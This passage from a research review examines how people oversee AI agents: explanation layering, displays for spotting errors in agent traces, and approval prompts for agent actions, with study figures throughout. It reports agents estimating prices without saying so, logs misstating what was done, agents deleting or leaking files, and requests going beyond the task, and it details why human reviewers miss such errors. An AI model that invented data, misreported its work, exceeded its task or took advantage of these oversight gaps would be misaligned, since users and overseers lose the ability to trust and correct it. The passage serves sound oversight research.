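The more recent *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) did compare layered explanations with unlayered ones. The explanations told users what data an AI system learned from, including who collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. The experiment tested a summary and a detailed version, each presented either all at once or with parts that readers opened on demand.

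According to the abstract, the 32 participants preferred the detailed explanations even though these took more mental effort. They also reported more trust in the system and felt they understood it better. Layering did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

Anik's own project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports nearly the opposite. Participants who saw the detailed text in layers wrote the best critiques of the AI system, with about as much mental effort as those who read a summary. It also reports that people preferred the summaries.

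The two accounts almost certainly describe the same study, because both have 32 participants, the same four combinations of depth and layering, and publication at the same 2026 conference. So they can't count as separate results, one against layering and one in favour.

The abstract is the more reliable account. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), a workshop paper by both researchers, matches it on effort and preference. The project page is also inconsistent. It says each participant saw only one of the four versions, but people normally need to see two before they can prefer one. If the page is right about the design, each group had only about eight people, too few to support its claim that one version "consistently outperformed" the rest.

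Layering might still reduce effort even if the abstract's finding is right. The detailed explanations averaged only 3.5 out of 7 for mental effort, so there was little to reduce. The result might differ in a busy control room. Layering might also save effort mainly when people leave some of the text unopened, because they read less, but they then risk missing something.

The study provides little evidence on whether layering helps people understand. Anik and Bunt asked participants to describe the system's strengths and weaknesses and tried to score the accuracy of these critiques. This was difficult because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same text. They also warn that people who feel well informed may overestimate what they know, so the higher ratings for learning may not mean that participants learned more. Their earlier experiment, with 39 participants, found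 that presenting such information as a story or as questions and answers could affect the accuracy of critiques, but it did not test layers.

### How often do people look?

Good measurements of how often people open a lower layer are hard to find. All 12 students in the E-meter interviews said they had looked at the program's feedback while writing, and eight said they had done so more than five times. But the feedback was already on the screen, so they didn't have to open anything to see it. Students used the button to reveal the coloured words only during a session with a researcher, which is weak evidence of what they would do alone.

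In their 2020 journal paper, Springer and Whittaker report that people were more likely to consult an explanation while they were still learning how the system worked. This makes sense for a mood gauge, but it could be a problem for operators, because someone who has used a system for a year may feel no need to check the details. If so, a trial with new users would overestimate how often experienced users check them.

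People can also open a layer without reading all of it. Anik and Bunt noticed that participants engaged with some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. They suggest that some readers may have looked for support for their first impressions, though the experiment did not establish this.

In interviews and observations reported in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users also often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence, and some said they would rather have guidance than see everything at once. The study recommends layered explanations for people who are tired or short of time. But these people are the least likely to open a second layer, so the recommendation works only if the first layer gives them enough to act on.

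### When does layering miss more than a raw dump?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on where the decisive fact is. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose each case has one decisive fact, which lies below the first layer with probability q. Readers notice it 95% of the time if it is on the first layer. If it is lower down, 30% of them open the layer, and 80% of those who do so recognise the fact. In a raw dump, they notice it 60% of the time. The chance of finding the fact in the layered display is then

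(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.95 − 0.71q

| Probability that the fact is below the first layer | Found in the layered display | Found in the raw dump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80.8% | 60% |
| 0.49 | About 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 52.4% | 60% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 60% |

Layering does much better than the dump when the designer usually puts the decisive fact on the first layer. The two formats tie when q is about 0.49. Above that, readers find more of the decisive facts with the dump, even though they miss four in ten. If they noticed only 40% of the decisive facts in the dump, as might happen with a very long log, layering would stay ahead until q reached about 0.77.

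With these numbers, choosing the first layer well matters more than persuading people to open the second. At q = 0.2, doubling the opening rate to 60% raises the share of facts found from 80.8% to 85.6%, while halving q to 0.1 instead raises it to 87.9%. But a designer can reduce q only for situations that someone has foreseen, so the opening rate still matters for unforeseen ones.

The 30% in the formula is the opening rate in cases where the decisive fact is in the lower layer. A company that logs clicks would normally see only the average over all cases, which could be very misleading. Suppose operators handle 100 cases, 20 of which have the decisive fact in the lower layer, and they open that layer 30 times in total. If good labels lead them to open it in all 20 of those cases and in 10 others, they find 92% of the decisive facts. If the first layer looks reassuring in those 20 cases,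 they might open the lower layer in only two of them and in 28 others. They would then find 77.6%, although the average opening rate is still 30%.

The calculation leaves out the time that each format takes and the harmless facts that readers mistake for warnings. It also assumes that one fact is enough to decide a case, but the operators at Three Mile Island needed to combine two. If a layered display puts one of those facts on the first layer and the other below it, an operator can read only the first layer and feel well informed.

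A company could measure the assumed numbers by planting decisive facts in the lower layers of training cases, then counting how many operators open the layer and how many of those recognise the fact. It could repeat the test after several months, once the display has become routine.

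## Which display helps people find errors in an AI agent's work?

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually presents an answer and a long trace of the steps it took, and someone has to decide whether to rely on the answer. In 2026, several research teams compared ways of displaying the trace by giving people finished tasks, many containing errors, and checking which errors they noticed.

### Why people judge a finished task from its trace

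*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

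Users can also watch the agent live, but many would rather not. Eight of the 12 participants in the first study said they would rather leave the agent running, do something else and come back. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. Most reviewed the work once it was finished, although some watched the intermediate steps of risky or ambiguous tasks.

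Someone who comes back to a finished task sees an answer such as "You will save $61" and can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right. They could redo the task themselves, but then the agent would have saved them no work. Otherwise, they have to look for evidence in the trace.

### The aquarium tickets

In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each participant ran three tasks at once, because the researchers wanted to encourage multitasking. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. The sum is simple:

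saving = 4 × (price of one day's tickets for the family) − price of the annual passes

Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Because the family visits four times, a guess $5 too high makes the saving $20 too high. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three worked out the correct answer.

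The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different ticket prices. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the point and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The pizza order usually succeeded, but one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

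Nine of the 12 participants found the trace too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. A ticket price that is wrong by a few dollars doesn't seem odd. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

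Some errors didn't matter to the people who found them. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Counting every deviation as a failure of oversight therefore overstates the problem a little, although nobody would knowingly base a purchase on an invented ticket price.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers made three summaries of the trace by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A text with citations explained the answer and linked underlined phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as, in the museum version of the ticket task, that the family would bring no guests.

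Participants imagined they had set the task earlier and just returned to it. They could open the full trace at any time. Each display came with three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
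| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the list of requirements on both correct and incorrect answers, so they were not simply rejecting more answers. But each display was tested on different tasks, and the errors may not have been equally hard to spot. With the requirements list, one wrong answer was that no gym near a park in Manhattan offered early classes, which a reader might doubt with any display. One of the flowchart tasks had a link to the wrong set of files for the dog genome, which few people would recognise at a glance.

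The scoring also varied by display. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. This probably inflated the score for citations.

Reviewing the agent's work seemed to save users very little time with any of the three displays. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand, and the average estimates were between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes. The reviews took about that long, and longer with the requirements list. The comparison is rough because thinking aloud slowed participants down and the answer scale for the estimates stopped at "10+".

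Participants disagreed about which display they liked, but on average they ranked requirements and citations highest and the original trace lowest. When eight participants ranked the displays by how well each would support checking, they put the original trace first, because of its detail, and the flowchart last.

### Why a sensible process persuaded people

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they might have followed a similar process themselves.

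These people were checking the agent's method, but many errors lie in how the agent carries it out. For example, an agent working out the saving on annual passes might have a reasonable plan to visit the website, find the prices and do the sum, but then guess one of the prices. In a flowchart, a box labelled "Find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the prices or guessed one, and a reader who agrees with the plan has little reason to open it.

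Comparing the agent's process with one's own can still help people notice a missing step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended, and a participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart can reveal that kind of omission, but it is much less likely to reveal that the agent did a listed step badly.

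Some participants also accepted a wrong answer because they saw supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had not opened all the screenshots.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured persuasion in a larger experiment with 125 people, split into five groups of 25. Participants had finished high school, and each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement, and most could not solve the problems themselves.

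| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and the model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues studied reasoning traces, the text that a language model generates before it answers. These traces contain no actions to check. People who saw the trace accepted more of the correct answers than people who saw no explanation, but the same share of wrong answers. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

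In a signal detection analysis, the reasoning trace and the arguments for and against were about equally helpful for telling wrong answers from correct ones. Sensitivity, which measures this ability, was about 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided arguments. But readers of the trace needed more evidence before calling an answer wrong, with a criterion of about 0.39 compared with 0.19 for readers of both arguments. Two-sided arguments would therefore be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences, although a difference of seven percentage points between groups of 25 is not firm evidence.

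More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they called the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they called the trace unhelpful. This doesn't prove that an appealing trace misled them, because people who already believed an answer may have rated its explanation more generously. But like the neonatal staff's preference for graphs, helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to which display works best.

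In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for errors in a model's chain of reasoning. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. They also accepted chains with missing steps because they thought the steps were too obvious to mention. Users of a flowchart could make the same mistake if they assume a missing detail was sensibly left out for brevity.

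A small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests the same. Participants considered ChatGPT's explanations important for judging its reliability. When ChatGPT gave them a wrong answer, they ended up agreeing with it in nine instances and disagreeing in four. The study cannot show how much the explanations contributed, since ChatGPT provided them by default.

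### Why people got lost without the process

People who used the requirements list, which hides the process and shows only whether the answer meets the requirements, found it hard to understand what the agent had done. One said the context was "very torn apart", and another could not fit the separate items into a decision. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with this display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

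Seeing events in order helps a reviewer because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent opens the wrong website at the start, everything it finds there is suspect. One participant relied on the order and had trouble with the citations, because the text could mention the last step first. A list of requirements also hides these dependencies, since every item may have a tick even though three of them rest on the same doubtful page.

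The confusion may even have helped people find errors, because it led them to recheck the evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this as a question for future research. If it is true, a less confusing list could be more pleasant to use but help people find fewer errors.

Participants also valued the list for showing what the agent had not found, which neither the flowchart nor the citations did. A screenshot can support a price the agent found, but a record of actions has no natural place for a price the agent failed to find.

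### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the trace. The interface showed the requirements and assumptions as an overview, and clicking an item scrolled to the relevant passage and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had not found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. The full trace remained on the screen.

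Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this layered interface and four with a copy of the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each task and could use a web browser.

The researchers report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread and corrects for small samples. If the 95% interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

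| Measure | Standard display | Layered interface | Effect size | 95% interval | Includes zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 | Yes |
| Time, all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 | Yes |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Confidence out of 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 | Yes |
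| Confidence when people found an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 | Yes |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 | No, but only just |
| Confidence when people accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 | Yes |

Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the standard display and 37 with the other. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole difference came from users of the standard display rejecting two correct answers.

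The layered interface may have reduced the time people needed to find errors. The average fell by 41 seconds, but the interval includes zero, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate the result when they say the interface reduced the time.

Of the nine intervals the researchers calculated, only the one for the rise in confidence about missed errors excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. If the interface had no effect on anything and the intervals were independent, the chance of at least one excluding zero would still be more than one in three.

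The pattern is still concerning. Among people who accepted an answer with the standard display, average confidence was 5.05 when the answer was correct and 3.64 when it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning to check the answer again. With the layered interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so low confidence no longer served as a warning.

The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent wrongly believed it had met it. One participant remarked that a tick didn't indicate any doubt. People also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere, though a correctly added total is still wrong if one of the prices is wrong.

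The experiment may have underestimated the interface's benefit because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. Some said they would not make that effort in everyday life, where they might depend more on the list.

### Much better results for VibeTrace

Yan and colleagues report a far larger improvement with VibeTrace, a tool for supervising coding agents. It turns the trace into a diagram of connected actions, with failed actions in red and larger symbols for actions that took longer. Clicking an action leads to the full record.

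In interviews, developers questioned whether agents' summaries of their own work were reliable, because the summaries often describe actions without evidence that they happened. The researchers therefore built the diagram from recorded actions.

Twenty people who had used coding agents took part in a test of VibeTrace. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about portions of real traces, five with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary log of OpenCode, the agent that VibeTrace runs on. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Participants got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log. They took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

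### Why do the results differ so much?

Chance is probably not the whole explanation. An improvement of 19 percentage points is about 1.3 times the typical spread between participants in the VibeTrace experiment. The upper end of the accuracy interval for Magentic-UI's layered interface was 0.94. But both experiments were small, so neither figure is precise.

The questions participants had to answer differed more than the displays they used. Someone choosing which step failed already knows that one did and has only a few options to consider, whereas someone returning to a finished task doesn't know whether there is an error, what kind it might be or how long to keep looking. The VibeTrace participants also saw only part of each trace, so other people had already narrowed the search.

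An experiment with longer material helps to separate these explanations. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about full traces from two research tasks, with 14 or 15 questions for each trace. They got 93% right in an average of 90 seconds with the AgentGUI interface, and 80% right in 145 seconds with the dashboard that came with the agent. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, so the comparison is closer to evidence-matched than those in most studies of agents.

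A structured display also helped people look things up in full traces, so the short excerpts can't be the only reason for the good VibeTrace result. But the AgentGUI participants were answering specific questions too, and the quiz included hints about where to look. One person's 50% score with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

In both experiments, the tool's designers wrote the questions. This can favour the tool even if everyone is honest, because designers tend to ask about what they built it to show. AgentGUI has a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity and a tab for previewing files. Of the five types of question, it saved significant amounts of time on the two about how the agent spent its time and what files it produced. VibeTrace marks failures in red, and some of its questions were about where an error was.

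But the team that built the layered interface for Magentic-UI also tested its own design and reported no meaningful gain in accuracy, so doing so does not guarantee a favorable result. The choice of questions probably matters more than who runs the study.

The displays were also tested against different baselines. VibeTrace was compared with a plain log in a terminal, while the other display was compared with the standard Magentic-UI display, which already had summaries, screenshots and links between them. That left less room for improvement. The results are therefore compatible. A structured display makes it much easier to find a particular fact in a trace, but someone who doesn't know which fact to look for may benefit much less.

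### Which errors does a diagram reveal?

In another experiment, Wu, Wang and colleagues (*From Review to Reuse*, 2026) found that a diagram did help people judge a whole result. Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns the trace of a finished task into a diagram in which each box is an operation and each line shows where its data went. Clicking a box shows its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks in 46 sessions. In half of these, they had the diagram as well as the usual chat window, which showed the prompt, the agent's progress and the result.

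Participants judged the task correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it. They also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the graph, compared with 57% without it.

This does not prove that a graph is the best arrangement. The graph contained information that the chat window did not, so people may have benefited from the extra information rather than the layout. Every task also contained an error, so people would have scored better if seeing the graph just made them more suspicious. But people who saw the graph also gave better answers about the process, which suggests that suspicion was not the only reason for their higher scores.

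The results varied with the type of error:

| What went wrong | Recognised with chat only | Recognised with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt swapped relevant and irrelevant articles, so each group went to the wrong place | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
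| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as a real place in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The swapped articles and the missing sheet were visible in the shape of the graph. One participant saw branches leading to two sheets and realised that "there should be a third branch". The clue for the customer reviews was a missing connection between two boxes, which most people overlooked. The fictional place did not affect the graph, because reading a CV and recording the candidate's location were the right steps.

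This may explain why Wu and colleagues found a diagram useful when the flowchart in the Magentic-UI study did so badly. Two of the four tasks in Wu's study had structural errors, and participants had a description of what the task required. The Magentic-UI flowchart was tested against other summaries, and its users often accepted sensible steps that the agent had carried out badly.

Accuracy also varied with how people used the graph. In ten sessions they checked only the final output, and they judged one of those correctly. One participant assumed the task had worked because there were three CVs and three entries in the results. In two sessions people checked only the graph, and both judgements were wrong. When they checked the output and the graph separately, they were right in four of eight sessions.

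People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output or rerunning a step and comparing the results. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, including 6 of the 10 without the graph. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to notice errors, so asking everyone to compare sources might not produce the same success rate.

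A display can at least make the comparison easy. Wu and colleagues recommend linking every step to the exact data it used and produced. A reviewer who doubts where a job candidate lives could then open the CV from the step that recorded the location and see that the place does not exist.

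## Does arranging the same facts differently change what people approve?

Someone who checks a finished task judges actions the agent has already taken. Refusing an approval request can prevent the harm entirely, but the agent waits for the person's answer, and the next request may arrive within seconds.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 AI agent products and found that 15 ask for approval during a task. A single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file the agent writes and each command it runs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers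 found no way to approve any in advance.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. In 158 of the reports, the agent had done harm. The others described attacks or weaknesses.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched the prompts off ("YOLO mode"). In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports belong to both groups.

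One of these prompts asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". This looks routine but is dangerous, because approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Another prompt made a harmless edit look alarming. The researchers had asked OpenAI's coding agent to replace one word in a file, and it requested permission to run a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the result.

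The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely write a public report about a prompt that worked. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. This is plausible, but they studied written reports and did not ask users why they switched the prompts off.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that runs the agent's commands but holds back the changes until the user accepts them, so the review screen can list the files that the agent actually changed, deleted or renamed. This does not work for actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a password or sending an email, so the display has to explain the effects of those actions in advance.

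### Why a harmful request can look ordinary

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approval requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

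About 77% of practitioners look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. About 67% are less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task.

These habits are sensible, but they would not catch the invoice request from the first section, where the agent asks to send the auditor a file built from raw rows instead of summary totals, because the request seems to fit the task, the recipient is correct and nothing gets deleted.

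### Four screens for one decision

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help people notice such problems. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. The agent was working with email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing, and had taken up to 12 steps before making each request.

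These are the screens from the first section: a *short description* of the action, the same prompt with *exact details*, a *full log* that also gives the user's instruction, and *linked facts*, which arrange the log's contents around the action's effect.

In the invoice case, the linked facts screen showed the user's instruction, quoted, at the top and the history beside the pending action. It highlighted the two events that mattered, and the reviewer could open and check them. Above the buttons was a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor.

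| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Linked facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests approved | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
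| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. Volunteers with the full log approved 27 fewer unsafe requests than those with the short description, and linking the facts was associated with a further drop of 10. The researchers give no interval for the larger difference of 22.5 percentage points, but even if it were as uncertain as the smaller one, the interval would exclude zero by a wide margin.

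The median decision took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description, and volunteers rated the work much more demanding.

People also became more inclined to refuse. The signal detection formulas from the first section separate this tendency from the ability to tell the requests apart. For the totals in the table, sensitivity is 1.26 with the short description, 1.45 with the exact details, 1.60 with the full log and 1.77 with the linked facts. The criterion falls in the same order, from 0.75 to 0.56, 0.35 and 0.19, which means that people needed less and less evidence before they refused.

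By a rough estimate, extra caution could account for about two thirds of the gap in unsafe approvals between the two screens. If volunteers with the linked facts had been just as ready to refuse as they actually were, but no better than those with the full log at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, they would still have approved only about 27% of the unsafe requests.

### Did the arrangement itself help?

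Only the comparison between the full log and the linked facts keeps the evidence the same. In the invoice case, the log already had an entry showing that raw rows were selected, so a volunteer who approved the request with the log had the decisive fact on the screen and either missed it or did not connect it with the attachment.

The 39 unsafe approvals with the log and 29 with the linked facts average about 2.0 and 1.5 per person, out of six. That difference of half a request is small to detect with 20 people per screen, since a few careless volunteers in one group could produce it. One person's decisions also tend to resemble each other, so 240 decisions from 20 people contain less information than 240 from 240 people.

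Using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking the facts reduced the approval rate for unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95% credible interval).

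The estimate still favours the linked facts. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is about a one in ten chance that the arrangement made no difference or did harm. This evidence would be good enough for a designer choosing between the two screens today, but it is too weak to establish that arrangement reduces unsafe approvals. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 90 people per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.9 points.

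The results for legitimate requests are just as uncertain. Linking the facts lowered the approval rate by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher, but that interval also includes zero. The clearest result is that people decided 5.4 seconds faster with the linked facts, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds faster. Workload was about the same, perhaps because people had less work to do piecing the story together but still had to read it.

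Even a much larger version of this experiment would not show which part of the linked screen helped, because the quoted instruction, the highlighted events and the combined statement all appeared together. Highlighting two events also marks them as important, which the plain log does not do. This is better described as a judgement about facts both groups had than as extra information, but the software has to get that judgement right. It always did in this experiment. The next section is about summaries that are wrong.

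### Where the linked facts made no difference

The researchers also divided the unsafe requests into types. Some types overlap, and the numbers are small.

| Type of unsafe request | Approved with full log | Approved with linked facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request itself reveals the problem, such as a forbidden recipient | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Only earlier events reveal the problem | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
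| The agent's work took 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| The problem depends on a connection across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Approvals also fell, from 10 to 7, when the request itself revealed the problem. Connecting past events should not matter in that case, so something else may explain the drop. It may be chance, or people may have benefited from seeing the restriction at the top of the screen and the exact action close by.

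The last row is more troubling, because people should need the most help in these cases. One statement may not be enough. Suppose an agent copies salary data into a spreadsheet, makes a chart from it, pastes the chart into a presentation and asks to share the presentation. The pasted chart still contains the data behind it. A statement that the presentation "contains a chart based on salary data" is true, but the reader may picture only a few harmless bars. To see the danger, the reader has to follow the data through every step.

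For such cases, Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of where the data went or a step-by-step derivation, but they have not tested either one. Diagrams of an agent's finished work have helped people notice some missing connections, but most reviewers overlooked others.

### Some people understand the request and allow it anyway

A clearer display can only change someone's decision if they would object to the request once they understood it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Plain-language prompts stated the data, recipient or amount involved.

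The 34 people who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task (96 of 238). Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not include a call. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call, so approving it doesn't mean they misread the prompt.

In the four-screen experiment, an unsafe request broke a restriction the user had stated, so approving it was more clearly a mistake. But the volunteers had not written those restrictions themselves, and no real invoices were at risk. People might read more carefully when the data are their own, or they might accept a breach of their own rule because it is convenient.

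### What changes when unsafe requests are rare?

Half of the requests in the four-screen experiment were unsafe. The volunteers saw an unsafe request about once a minute, so they had good reason to keep checking. An employee who approves requests from an agent in real use may go weeks without seeing one.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, as in the invented example in the first section, and that people respond as they did in the experiment. People shown the linked facts would stop about one more unsafe request than people shown the full log, and would refuse about 17 more legitimate ones. This may be worthwhile if a refusal only makes the agent ask again, because nobody can take back a leaked file. But these figures depend on people staying as attentive as they were during a 20-minute session.

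Research on habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition, suggests that rearranging the same facts would not change what people approve. In a controlled study by Anthropic, testers refused a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, and there are other reasons to treat them with caution. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People who had already answered 50 prompts may have been tired, or may have been hastier from the start. Still, the drop is large, and a test with one dangerous request among dozens is closer to daily work than a test with six out of 12.

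Volunteers in the four-screen experiment who saw only a short description refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% overall. The people, requests and prompts all differed, so the rarity of unsafe requests can't explain the whole gap, but the gap is what one would expect if people check more carefully when they often find problems.

Other evidence supports this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of practitioners said they had become less careful about approval requests over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' finished code. They approved 27.9% of it in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while making 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' code may have improved over that period, which would justify some of the extra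 approvals.

Many users also set up their tools to show fewer approval prompts, and a clearer prompt can't help when it isn't shown. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission prompts switched off. About 5% of active users of the command-line version have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad.

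### Would a better screen survive daily use?

At the median speeds in the four-screen experiment, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the linked facts and 27 with the short description. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues already complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If a company used the linked screen for every request, people might soon look only at the buttons.

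Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to stop people from approving actions beyond the task. In a second group in Yan's experiment, 35 people each began by setting rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, never do it, or ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

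This comparison is loose, because it leaves out actions that people's own rules had already settled, and Yan did not assign everyone in the second group at random. Still, it counts against the idea that people automatically use the time they save to read the remaining prompts more carefully. People in both groups reported a strong sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference.

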